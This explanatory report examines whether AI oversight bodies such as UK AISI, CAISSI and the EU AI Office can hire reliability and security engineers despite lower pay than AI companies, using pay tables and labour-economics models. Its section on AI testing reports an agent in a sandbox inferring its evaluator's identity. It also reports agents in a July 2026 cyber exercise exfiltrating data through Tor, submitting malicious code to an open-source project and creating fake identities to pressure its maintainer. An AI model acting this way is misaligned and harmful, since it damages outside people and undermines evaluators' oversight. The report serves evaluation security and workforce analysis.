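# Where reliability and security engineers work, and whether AI oversight bodies and safety research can hire them

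## The engineers, their possible employers and the rules that set their pay

Reliability engineers keep large computer systems running, and security engineers defend those systems against intrusion. They work in finance, at large technology companies and frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable AI models), in governments, and at non-profit safety research groups. Finance and technology usually pay far more than governments and non-profits. Since 2023 governments have also set up AI oversight bodies, which test, monitor or regulate advanced AI. These bodies need the same engineers to run dangerous tests without accidents and to check what companies tell them. Economists, auditors and former officials have gathered very different kinds of evidence on how far pay decides where the engineers go, and on whether oversight bodies can hire enough of them despite lower pay.

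The three best-known oversight bodies are British, American and European. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI systems before their public release, according to its *About* page. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute, and evaluates commercial models under voluntary agreements. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then went by the name CAISI until autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding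 agents.

### What the engineers do

Google created the job title "site reliability engineer" in the early 2000s, when it put software engineers in charge of running its services. Suppose the target for a payment service is that 99.9 percent of requests succeed, which allows about 43 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month. One night an update breaks the service. The reliability engineer on call restores the previous version and works out why the update passed its tests. Over the following week, the same engineer rewrites the release software so that each new version goes to one server in a hundred first, and no further if errors rise. Restoring service is more urgent, but the rewrite makes this an engineering job because it prevents the next failure of the same kind.

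UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement that closed in July 2026, gives a good example of security work. The person hired would write reusable "infrastructure as code", meaning text files from which a cloud provider's software builds servers and networks. A researcher testing a model could then use these files to create an environment with logging switched on, passwords stored properly and no route to other people's data, without knowing how any of it works. UK AISI wanted someone who would rather build ready-made setups like this than write a policy.

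Cybersecurity statistics often count alert analysts and compliance staff together with engineers. An analyst reviews a queue of warnings, decides which are real and passes on the serious cases. Compliance staff compare an organisation's practices with a written standard and collect evidence for auditors. A security engineer builds the software that produces the analyst's warnings, and may also automate some compliance work (UK AISI lists "reducing audit toil" among the tasks). A government that has hired fifty analysts may therefore still have nobody who can build a safe environment for testing AI models.

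UK AISI asked for a very good software engineer who thinks like an attacker. It did not insist on a security background and promised to teach the rest on the job. That greatly widens the field of candidates, but it also means UK AISI competes with every employer of good software engineers.

Job titles are an unreliable guide to who does this work in the oversight bodies. None of CAISSI's six teams is an infrastructure or platform team. Its Frontier Assessment team is responsible for both building systems for large, fast evaluations and doing the assessments. A search for reliability engineers by title at CAISSI would probably find none, even if several people there work mainly on reliability.

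### Why AI testing needs them

An evaluation of a dangerous capability usually involves an AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Evaluators put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines meant to keep it away from everything else, but sandboxes can leak information. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform had, despite countermeasures, worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of recent research. Containing an agent takes ordinary security engineering, applied to a program that looks for ways around the controls. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, advises testers to limit an agent's permissions,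 issue credentials that expire quickly and rehearse the emergency shutdown. It warns them against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

Someone who copies a model's weights, the files that hold the trained model, can run it anywhere, remove its developer's safeguards and keep it for good. The company that trained a leading model is mainly responsible for guarding its weights, but oversight bodies also have access worth stealing. UK AISI tests several frontier models before release, and as a trusted tester it can switch off the filters that block hacking requests. An intruder with a UK AISI researcher's login might therefore reach a more dangerous version of a model than the public can use.

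Large evaluation runs need reliability engineers partly because equipment failures can corrupt the results. If a machine crashes halfway through a task, a badly written scoring program records that the model failed. The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose each step of a run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting an equipment fault that ends the run. A run of 100 steps then finishes about 90 percent of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps only about 37 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Testers have good reason to use longer runs, since UK AISI has found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes how capable the agent appears. Without engineers to recover or repeat the broken runs, a tester will tend to underestimate the model.

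The fourth need is incident response, which UK AISI had to carry out in July 2026. It had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, over 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Their later review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including fake identities that an agent had created to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

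UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access to copy the conditions of a real attacker, so the agents had not broken out of the sandbox. By its own account, UK AISI had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself, and the alert came from general monitoring after the fact.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs the tests and their surroundings. Several teams had worked on these with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, and most testing could resume that week, about nine weeks after the alert. This is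 weak evidence of a staff shortage, since UK AISI blamed its own decisions about the test and had a security team capable of catching the problem. It is much better evidence that UK AISI depends on engineers, because how fast they could rebuild the test environment determined when it could resume its riskiest evaluations.

### How each employer sets pay

Companies negotiate pay with the engineers they hire. In finance, an engineer typically receives a salary and an annual bonus that varies with the firm's results and the engineer's own. Some firms pay part of the bonus years later, so that anyone who leaves early forfeits that part. Large technology companies rely more on shares. A grant commonly passes to the employee in portions over four years. If $400,000 of shares is split evenly over that period, the engineer gets $100,000 a year on top of salary if the share price stays the same, $200,000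 a year if it doubles soon after the grant, and less than $100,000 a year if it falls. Frontier AI companies also use shares or similar stakes, but employees of an unlisted company can turn them into cash only when the company or its investors arrange a sale.

For this reason the useful measure is total compensation, which includes salary, bonus, shares, pension and other benefits. Comparing salaries alone leaves out much of what companies pay, and comparisons that include shares depend heavily on the year they are made.

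Non-profit safety groups also set their own salaries and can act quickly. One is the AI evaluator METR, which UK AISI has approached for an independent review of its July incident. However, these groups depend largely on grants and donations and have no shares to offer staff.

Most white-collar employees of the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15, ten steps in each grade, and an adjustment for local wages. A post's grade depends on its duties, and employees move up the steps mainly through length of service. Congress has capped pay on the scale at a rate for political appointees, Executive Schedule level IV. The cap is $197,200 in the 2026 Washington pay table from OPM, the federal personnel agency, and steps 6 to 10 of GS-15 all pay that amount. With regular increments and no cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000. Under the standard waiting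 periods, an engineer takes eleven years to go from step 6 to step 10, and in Washington gets no raise in that time unless the cap rises. Economists use the term pay compression for this situation, in which the most skilled people on the scale earn little more than people who only have experience.

CAISI's employees are on a different pay system, because NIST classifies its jobs by career path and pay band instead of grade. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) chart shows five bands alongside the fifteen grades, so each band covers a wide range of pay. Managers also have more say over pay. Each one runs a "pay pool", a group of staff on the same career path in one part of the organisation, controls its fund for raises and makes the final decision on bonuses. NIST (2012) said the system was meant to help it compete for good researchers, partly through higher starting salaries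 and through allowances for people it wants to recruit or keep. The bands still run parallel to the General Schedule, so they help an engineer start higher and get raises faster more than they increase maximum pay. Agencies can pay somewhat more by creating special senior-level or scientific posts, for which a Federal Register notice gives a 2026 maximum of $228,000, about 16 percent over the General Schedule cap.

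The European Commission in Brussels pays by grade and step under staff rules that cover all the EU institutions. Permanent officials in the administrator group run from grade AD 5 to AD 16. They move up a step automatically every two years but need a promotion to reach the next grade. The Commission also employs contract agents for fixed terms on a separate and generally lower scale, and the AI Office has recruited technical specialists this way. Starting pay depends largely on qualifications and years of experience, whatever a company might offer the same person. The full package is worth more than the basic salary suggests, because many foreign staff get an expatriation allowance and employees pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax.

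UK AISI pays its engineers a base salary on the civil service scale plus a "technical allowance". It placed the security post outside the framework that governs most digital jobs in the British government, saying that the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The top two of its five pay levels have the same base salary, £74,605, and differ only in the allowance. The allowance does not count towards the pension. UK AISI contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to the pension, but at the top level the base is just over half of the £145,000 total.

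### Direct hire and security clearance

A US agency normally has to assess applicants against one another and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets it skip those steps for jobs where the government has found a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. NIST used this authority to recruit security researchers for CAISSI, which then had a different name. The official making the choice received every applicant who met the minimum requirements, with no ranking or veterans' preference. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring but doesn't change the pay. Other conditions still apply, including a financial disclosure form, a drug test and possibly a one-year trial period. The job ends after that period unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest.

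A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Employers differ in when applicants must have it. UK AISI makes the security engineer's appointment conditional on "SC" clearance, one of the British government's standard levels, but sponsors newcomers through the process. It normally expects five years' residence in Britain. For a CAISSI post evaluating AI hacking skills, NIST accepted only applicants who already held TS/SCI, a clearance for top-secret intelligence material. People usually get that clearance through a job in the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors, so the requirement excludes nearly everyone whose career has been at a technology company. NIST advertised this post under direct-hire authority too, declaring a severe shortage of candidates. The clearance requirement may well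 be justified, but it ruled out most of the candidates available. All CAISSI employees must be US citizens, whereas UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

### What staffing capacity means

An oversight body has staffing capacity when its posts are funded and filled by people with the right skills, who stay long enough to be useful and have the access and authority to do the work. Higher pay mainly helps with recruitment and retention. It cannot fill a post that does not exist or is closed to applicants. At the end of September 2026, for example, all six of CAISSI's teams were "not hiring at this time". The number of posts filled can also be misleading if a body that needs engineers meets its target with analysts. A body that recruits well can still lose capacity if people leave just as they have learned how its systems work.

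The three bodies differ most in their access and authority, which have little to do with salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They also point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. CAISSI depends on voluntary agreements too. The EU AI Office can demand documents from a company, require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and impose fines. It needs engineers who can tell whether the answers it gets are true.

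## Pay records: how wide the gap is

Across the whole US federal workforce, the pay gap between government and private employers is modest, and people without a degree usually earn more in government. But a frontier AI company can pay a senior engineer two to four times what an oversight body would.

### Federal workers and similar private workers

The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) is one of the most thorough comparisons. It uses pay data from a monthly household survey and estimates, at each level of education, what large private firms paid people who resembled federal workers in occupation, years of experience, location, veteran status and demographic traits such as sex and marital status. A raw comparison would be misleading because 66 percent of federal workers have at least a bachelor's degree, compared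 with 43 percent of private-sector workers. The table shows how far federal pay was above or below private pay in 2022.

| Highest education | Wages | Benefits | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Some college | +12% | +91% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |

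Most engineers have a bachelor's or master's degree, and workers with those degrees receive about as much total compensation in government as outside it. But that result depends on benefits, above all retirement income, which federal workers receive only if they stay long enough. The analysts also counted benefits at their cost to the employer. They cite research on schoolteachers suggesting that workers would give up wages equal to only a small part of that cost to get a larger pension. For an engineer who plans to spend three years in government, the wage column is therefore more relevant than total compensation.

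The comparison leaves out company stock options. The analysts judged that the benefits they omitted cost less, on average, than those they counted. That judgment is reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but a large technology company may pay a senior engineer a third or more of total compensation in shares. The bottom row of the table is also a poor guide to engineers' pay because it includes doctors and lawyers.

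Between 2011 and 2015, federal workers with a bachelor's degree earned 5 percent more in wages than similar private workers, but by 2022 they earned 10 percent less, mainly because annual federal raises had been smaller than private wage growth. The analysts expected the 2024 raise to exceed private wage growth that year, but the 2026 raise was just 1 percent, and according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* the local supplements stayed at their 2025 percentages.

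The Congressional Budget Office did not adjust for ability or drive, which can differ greatly between people with the same degree, occupation and experience. The table overstates what a typical federal worker would gain by leaving if the government attracts less capable people within each group, and understates it if the government attracts more capable ones. The Federal Salary Council, which advises on local pay, compares similar jobs instead of similar workers and finds a much larger federal shortfall. But federal workers move into higher positions sooner, so a comparison by job may match them with private workers who have more experience.

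### Cybersecurity pay

*Comparison of Public and Private Sector Cybersecurity and IT Workforces* (Romanosky, Schwindt and Johnson, 2023), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Defense Department, covers only computing jobs. It uses US labour statistics for 2012 to 2021. The information sector, which includes software and internet companies, paid information security analysts 50 percent more on average than the public sector did, and 20 percent more than other private industries did. These figures imply that private employers outside the information sector paid about 25 percent more than public ones (1.5 divided by 1.2). A government body therefore faces a pay gap about twice as wide when it competes with a software company as when it competes with a manufacturer or a hospital.

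Public employers paid IT support staff considerably more than private employers did and hired relatively more of them, while private employers hired relatively more software developers and testers. So within computing too, government pays relatively well for routine work and relatively badly for specialist work. The 50 percent figure probably understates the gap for security engineers, because the official category "information security analyst" also includes people who monitor alerts.

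Percentages in these studies are easy to misread because they use different bases. If a company pays 50 percent more than a government, the government pays 33 percent less than the company. Similarly, the federal shortfall of 29 percent for people with doctorates or professional degrees equals a private premium of about 40 percent.

Axios' *Cybersecurity's public-private salary gap* reports a smaller gap, using figures from Lightcast, a labour market research firm. Private employers advertised cybersecurity salaries 12 percent above public ones in 2019, 8 percent in 2020, 15 percent in 2021 and 14 percent in the part of 2022 for which Lightcast had data. Typical public pay took three years to reach the private level of 2019. Lightcast's private average covers every industry, which partly explains why its gap is much narrower than RAND's figure for the information sector. It also counts only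 advertised salaries, not shares. The series ends before frontier AI companies began hiring on their present scale, so it is useful mainly as history.

### What the oversight bodies offer

National statistics are not detailed enough to separate out the small group of engineers who could do senior work at an oversight body. Job advertisements are more useful because they give the pay for a particular kind of work in a particular city.

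*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical roles at several of these employers, converted to dollars. It lists $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. METR, the non-profit evaluator, pays $200,000 to $340,000 for roles such as research engineer. Senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies earn $241,000 to $422,000, and more than $724,000 in some roles, excluding shares. The EU figures come from official salary grades. The company figures come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, so they depend on who chose to report and how accurately.

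UK AISI's current advertisements allow a check. The one for a security engineer, discussed earlier for its pension terms, sets out the whole scale:

| UK AISI level | Salary including technical allowance |
|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *Software Engineer* advertisement for its Core Technology team lists the same pay scale. That team hosts AI models and builds the systems that run evaluations at scale, which makes it the closest thing UK AISI has to a reliability engineering group. UK AISI was still using this pay scale in August 2026, in its *Expression of Interest* for engineers who want to work on controlling AI agents.

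The dollar range in *Regulating AI Agents* matches the salaries for levels 5 to 7 almost exactly at an exchange rate of about $1.21 to the pound. At $1.30, the same salaries come to $136,500 to $188,500, which raises the top figure by more than $13,000. Any ranking of employers in different countries is therefore approximate.

UK AISI's technical pay is unusually high for a publicly funded employer in Britain. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year security engineering post at £45,505 to £51,465. The bottom of UK AISI's technical scale is well above that, though the posts may differ in seniority. UK AISI reserves its higher pay for technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that it pays policy staff $49,000 to $74,000, less than the EU AI Office, which pays policy officers, lawyers and engineers in the same range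 of $52,000 to $109,000. Unlike the European Commission, the British government has in effect raised pay for the group that companies compete hardest to hire.

The EU figures are for basic salary, so they exclude the expatriation allowance and don't account for the EU's separate tax on its staff. Including both would narrow the gap in take-home pay for an engineer who moves to Brussels from another country, but a gap would remain because the top of UK AISI's range is about 60 percent above the top of the EU AI Office's.

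In the United States, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025 for an AI research scientist at CAISI, based in Washington or San Francisco. By February 2026, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200. The maximum had risen by $2,000, to the General Schedule pay cap.

Few recruits are likely to start at that maximum. CAISI advertised the agent security post at two of NIST's pay bands. The lower band stopped at $187,093 in 2026, according to a NIST (2026) notice for a biology post in the same band. For the higher band, NIST required a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-14 level. Applicants can count experience in a company, but they have to show that it was equivalent.

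The cap has more effect in San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* adds 46.34 percent to basic pay there to reflect local wages, but the cap is the same as elsewhere. A GS-15 employee in San Francisco reaches the $197,200 cap at step 3 of 10, compared with step 6 in Washington. Without the cap, regular increments would take step 10 to about $240,000. The local supplement is meant to help agencies compete in expensive cities, but the cap cancels much of it for the most senior engineers.

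METR's lowest figure for a technical role, $200,000, is higher than the maximum in CAISSI's advertisements. Federal pay rules are a better explanation for this part of the gap than the profit motive, which cannot be the cause because METR is a non-profit.

### What companies offer

Anthropic's *Software Security Engineer*, a London post listed in September 2026, had a salary range of £255,000 to £325,000. The bottom of that range is 76 percent above UK AISI's top salary, £145,000, for similar work in the same city. The range for Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, AI Reliability Engineering* (2026), also in London, was higher, at £325,000 to £390,000. UK AISI's Core Technology team also recruits up to staff level, a rank above senior at most technology companies, but pays at most £145,000.

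American salaries are similar. Anthropic has advertised a reliability post in its US offices at $325,000 to $485,000. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by a former OpenAI executive, advertised a *Site Reliability Engineer* post at $350,000 to $475,000. These advertisements broadly support the employee reports that *Regulating AI Agents* relied on, though the salary for the London reliability post is above the usual range in those reports.

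None of these ranges includes shares. In one advertisement, Anthropic offers infrastructure engineers base pay of $405,000 to $485,000, plus equity, benefits and possibly incentive pay, but does not state the value of the equity. Pay transparency laws in several US states require employers to publish salary ranges, but engineers usually learn the size of a share grant only when they receive an offer. Advertisements therefore omit what may be the largest difference between company and government pay.

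Other private employers pay much less than Anthropic. Lloyds Banking Group's *AI Security Engineering Lead* (2026) offered £107,304 to £130,000 in London in August 2026, and £92,701 to £115,000 elsewhere in Britain. Levels 5 and 6 at UK AISI pay about the same as the London post, not counting any bonus from the bank. An engineer at Lloyds could move to UK AISI without a large pay cut, and might get a raise.

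The Lloyds range shows that UK AISI can match the pay of some large private employers, and that its pay problem is greatest when it competes with an AI company for the same person. Lloyds is mainly a high-street bank, so its pay is a poor guide to pay at trading firms, where bonuses make advertised salaries unreliable anyway.

### Why the averages and the advertisements can both be right

The pay gap can average 10 to 30 percent even if private pay at the top is several times government pay, because few people work at the top and the government's pay scale is compressed. The example below shows what 100 hypothetical engineers would earn in private and government jobs.

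| Engineers | Private pay | Government pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $110,000 | $115,000 |
| 25 | $170,000 | $155,000 |
| 5 | $600,000 | $197,000 |

Average pay is $149,500 in private companies and $129,100 in government, or 14 percent less. But a typical engineer in this group earns slightly more in government. The top five would earn three times as much in a company, but they are too few to move the average much. A modest raise would do almost nothing to attract those five, though a recruiter who knew only the 14 percent figure would expect it to be enough.

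The Congressional Budget Office found a similar pattern in real wages. In 2022, federal workers with a bachelor's degree had a higher median wage than their private-sector counterparts, but a 10 percent lower average. The lowest-paid quarter of workers earned more in government at every level of education, while the highest-paid quarter earned less among those with at least a bachelor's degree. For managers, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of wages was 44 percent smaller in government than in private firms. The analysts suggest that federal pay rules may be the cause. The narrower pay range also affects who chooses public work.

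Averages also miss pay at the top because of who was sampled. The survey covered 1,155 federal workers of every kind, from airport screeners to nurses, so it can have included very few senior security engineers. Adjusting for education or occupation cannot make up for that shortage of data.

### One engineer, five employers

Suppose a senior security engineer could get an offer at the top of the published range from each of five employers. The example below converts pounds at $1.30 and adds the employer's pension contribution. UK AISI contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, or £21,613, which is about 15 percent of the full £145,000 salary. The same rate applied to the full salary would give about £42,000.

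The other pension figures are assumed to be 20 percent of basic salary at CAISSI and the EU AI Office, and 5 percent at METR and Anthropic. The EU cash figure includes an assumed expatriation allowance of 16 percent. For Anthropic, the example uses an assumed grant of $800,000 in shares over four years, or $200,000 a year at the share price on the day of the grant.

| Employer | Yearly cash pay | Employer pension | Shares | Total |
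|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $126,400 | $21,800 | none | $148,200 |
| UK AISI | $188,500 | $28,100 | none | $216,600 |
| CAISSI | $197,200 | $39,400 | none | $236,600 |
| METR | $340,000 | $17,000 | none | $357,000 |
| Anthropic, London | $422,500 | $21,100 | $200,000 | $643,600 |

Anthropic's package is worth about three times UK AISI's and more than four times the EU AI Office's. The three public bodies' packages are much closer to one another than to Anthropic's. CAISSI's is worth more than UK AISI's in this comparison, but it would be worth less if the pound rose above about $1.42.

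The shares are the least certain part of the Anthropic total. If they doubled in value soon after the grant, the total would be about $844,000 a year, or 3.9 times UK AISI's. If the engineer could never sell them, the remaining salary of about $444,000 would still be about twice UK AISI's total.

Pensions change the result far less. Doubling the assumed contribution at CAISSI would add about $39,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the pay gap between CAISSI and Anthropic. The figures are also before tax and ignore living costs. This matters most for the EU AI Office, because the EU's tax on its staff is usually lower than Belgian income tax.

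The example assumes that all five employers want the same person, which advertisements cannot establish. Two engineers whom UK AISI rates at level 7 would have identical pay records there but could give up very different amounts of salary by staying. One might fail Anthropic's interviews and have a bank job at £130,000 as the realistic alternative, and so give up nothing. The other might be good enough for the top of Anthropic's range and give up £180,000 a year.

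Pay records also don't show why anyone moved. If two engineers leave UK AISI for the same £325,000 job, one may have gone for the money and the other for the chance to work on much larger systems. A raise might have kept the first, but probably not the second.

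## Economic models of who chooses public work

Economists who model the choice between government and company jobs usually assume that people differ in how much they could earn elsewhere and in how much pay they would give up to do work they value. Differences in outside earnings explain why governments tend to lose their most skilled engineers, while differences in willingness to give up pay explain why some of those engineers stay. A small oversight body may need only a few of them.

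### Sorting by skill

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described a village whose people could hunt rabbits or catch trout for a living. Each villager chose the work that paid better given their abilities, so neither the hunters nor the fishers were a random sample of the village. *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* (Hotz, 2011) traces formal work on self-selection to Roy's article. The labour economist George Borjas later applied the idea to government in *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector*. Pay rises much faster with skill in the private sector than in the public sector, so the most skilled people gain most by choosing a company.

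The invented figures below show the effect. Company pay starts at $120,000 and rises 40 percent with each level of skill, while government pay starts at $135,000 but rises only 10 percent.

| Skill level | Company pay | Government pay | Pay cut in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $135,000 | none |
| 2 | $168,000 | $148,500 | 12% |
| 3 | $235,200 | $163,400 | 31% |
| 4 | $329,300 | $179,700 | 45% |
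| 5 | $461,000 | $197,700 | 57% |

If engineers care only about money, the government can hire only those at level 1. If everyone would accept a pay cut of up to 20 percent, it can also hire those at level 2. If company pay then rises by 15 percent while government pay stays frozen, the cut at level 2 grows to 23 percent, and those engineers, the government's best, leave first. The engineers at level 1 stay because a company would pay them only $3,000 more.

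With company pay at its original amount, the government would have to offer level 3 engineers about $188,000, a raise of 15 percent, to attract them. If its rules require the same percentage raise at every level, it would also pay 15 percent more to engineers at levels 1 and 2, who would have joined anyway. UK AISI's technical allowance avoids much of that cost because it goes only to technical staff.

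Ranking engineers on a single scale makes this result look more certain than it is. Roy's villagers had two skills, and a good hunter might be a poor fisher. In the standard version of the model, the logarithms of public and private pay each follow a bell curve. Government then gets people who are below average at government work only if the correlation between the two skills is higher than the spread of public pay divided by the spread of private pay. If public pay varies half as much as private pay, the correlation has to be above 0.5. It may well be lower than that for diplomats, but it is probably much higher for reliability engineers, since recovering a failed server is much the same job in a bank and in a ministry. The pessimistic version of the model therefore fits these engineers better than it fits most civil servants.

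The public sector hires better-educated people than the private sector does, which seems to contradict the model. *Public Employment Redux*, which uses US data, finds the same pattern within industries and within two-thirds of detailed occupations. But the sorting model also applies among people with the same education, so an agency can have a larger share of staff with master's degrees than a software company and still lose the best engineers with that degree.

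*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models an employer that oversees the companies it competes with for staff. People of varying ability choose between working for banks and regulating them, and some get satisfaction or useful training from regulating. In the model, bankers end up more skilled on average, and during a financial boom banks draw away the best regulators and misbehaviour increases. In an extension outlined in the Tinbergen Institute's *Bankers and Regulators* (2010), young regulators build up skills on the job and the best of them switch to banking mid-career. An AI oversight body has the same difficulty, because an engineer who has spent three years testing frontier models has experience that AI companies will pay for.

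### Pay that people will give up

A compensating differential is the extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks, or the pay that people forgo because they like the work. *Wealth Effects and Earnings Premiums for Job Hazards* (1978) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that competition tends to equalise the overall advantages of different jobs in the same area. Sherwin Rosen developed the modern version, and in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* he treats it as a problem of matching workers to jobs. The people who mind night shifts least take them, so an employer has to satisfy only the people it needs to hire, whose tastes may be far from average.

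For an engineer with a government offer, the rule is:

g ≥ (1 − d) × p

Here g is public pay, p is what the engineer could earn privately, and d is the largest pay cut the engineer would accept, as a fraction of p. Everything about the job except pay affects d, including its purpose, colleagues, hours and paperwork. The job requires a cut of 1 − g/p, and the engineer joins if d is at least that large.

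Suppose g is $195,000, just under the US government's General Schedule pay cap. The number of engineers who would join depends on how d varies among them, which nobody has measured well. For illustration, assume that d is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 percent, so that many engineers would accept a small cut and a few would accept a very large one. The share who would accept a cut of at least x is e^(−x/0.2). The table also shows the effect of raising g to $250,000.

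| Private pay | Cut at $195,000 | Willing | Cut at $250,000 | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $220,000 | 11% | 57% | none | 100% |
| $400,000 | 51% | 8% | 38% | 15% |
| $700,000 | 72% | 3% | 64% | 4% |

The raise roughly doubles the number of willing engineers among those who could earn $400,000, but increases it by only about half among those who could earn $700,000.

Three percent of 10,000 engineers is 300 people, so an oversight body with fifty engineering posts might fill them all without matching other employers' pay. A government that wants strong security teams in every ministry needs thousands of engineers and would quickly run out of willing candidates.

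But most of the 300 would never apply. Suppose half could meet the nationality and clearance rules, a third of those live in the right city or would move there, and a fifth of that group are ready to change jobs in a given year. That leaves ten people a year. If engineers stay for three years on average, fifty posts require about 17 recruits a year, so the body would fall short if it hired only people who could earn $700,000. If there are also 10,000 engineers who could earn $400,000, the same arithmetic gives about 26 a year, which is enough.

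The 20 percent mean is probably too high for the general public. In *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) asked representative samples of working-age people in the Netherlands and Germany for the lowest wage they would accept in each of several jobs, which differed in how much they benefited others. On average, people would give up 5.5 percent of their wage for the more beneficial job in the Netherlands and 2.3 percent in Germany. Fewer than half would give up anything, and the published version (2025) likewise reports that only a minority would. About 20 percent wanted higher pay for the more beneficial job, which fits the researchers' theory that some people think useful work deserves more pay.

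With a mean of 5.5 percent, the exponential formula would leave about one willing engineer in 11,000 at private pay of $400,000. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose 97 percent of engineers would accept no cut at all and 3 percent would accept a cut of 75 percent. The mean is then 2.25 percent, almost exactly the German average, yet 300 engineers in 10,000 would leave a $700,000 job for one at $195,000. A survey of ordinary workers can establish that such people are uncommon. It cannot establish that there are too few of them to staff a small body. (The exponential curve has its own fault at this extreme: about a quarter of the willing engineers in the table's bottom row would, taken literally, work for nothing. Without them the share is 2 percent.)

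The German respondents valued flexible work at 9.8 percent of their wage, much more than social benefit. Public employers may already benefit from this preference. Anders Humlum and two other economists asked workers to compare their current and previous jobs, and found that public administration offers relatively good conditions and relatively low pay, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Money Versus Perks* (2025). An oversight body can offer some of these conditions more easily to a researcher than to a reliability engineer, who has to be on call in case an evaluation fails at night.

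Actual wages are only an indirect guide to d. Able people tend to get both higher pay and better conditions, so raw comparisons can make pleasant work appear to pay a premium. Studies that follow the same workers from job to job reduce this bias but have revealed others, as Lavetti (2023) explains in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*.

### Why large companies can outbid other employers

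Rosen also wrote the classic account of very high pay, *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A singer who was slightly better than her rivals could once earn only slightly more, because a concert hall holds a limited number of people. Once she can sell recordings to millions of listeners, the same small advantage lets her earn far more than they do.

Software spreads an engineer's work in a similar way. A company with revenue of $100 billion a year takes in about $190,000 a minute. If one reliability engineer would prevent ten more minutes of complete outage a year than the next-best candidate, hiring that engineer protects up to $1.9 million of revenue. At a company with revenue of $1 billion, the same engineer protects up to $19,000. The true gain is smaller either way, since some customers come back later and revenue is not profit, but the larger company can still afford to pay a premium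 a hundred times as large for the better engineer. How much it actually pays depends on whether other large companies want the same person.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, worked out the mathematics for chief executives. In their model a manager's talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so talent is worth more at a larger company and the best manager ends up at the largest. Each company looks for a better manager until the extra pay equals the extra value:

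w′(n) = C × S(n)^γ × T′(n)

The left side is the change in pay from one rank of manager to the next. On the right, S is the company's size, T′ is the change in talent between those ranks, C measures how much talent matters, and γ measures how fully talent's effect grows with company size. When Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to US data, they found that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent. Yet the best earned over 500 percent more, because 0.016 percent of a company worth $500 billion is $80 million.

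Applying this model to engineers is an analogy, since a company has one chief executive but may have thousands of engineers. Two average engineers can often replace one good one when the work is a queue of routine requests, but they are much less likely to do so when the task is to design the release system on which every product depends. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, lecture slides for an MIT course, Autor (2026) stresses that pay need not be proportional to skill where an employer cannot combine several workers into one "super-worker". The model therefore explains the pay of a few senior engineers better than the pay of most.

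Gabaix and Landier also show that if a small fraction of companies decides to pay more, perhaps through poor management, the others have to respond and everyone's pay can rise considerably. A few AI companies with generous investors could have the same effect on engineers' pay, whether or not the work is worth that much.

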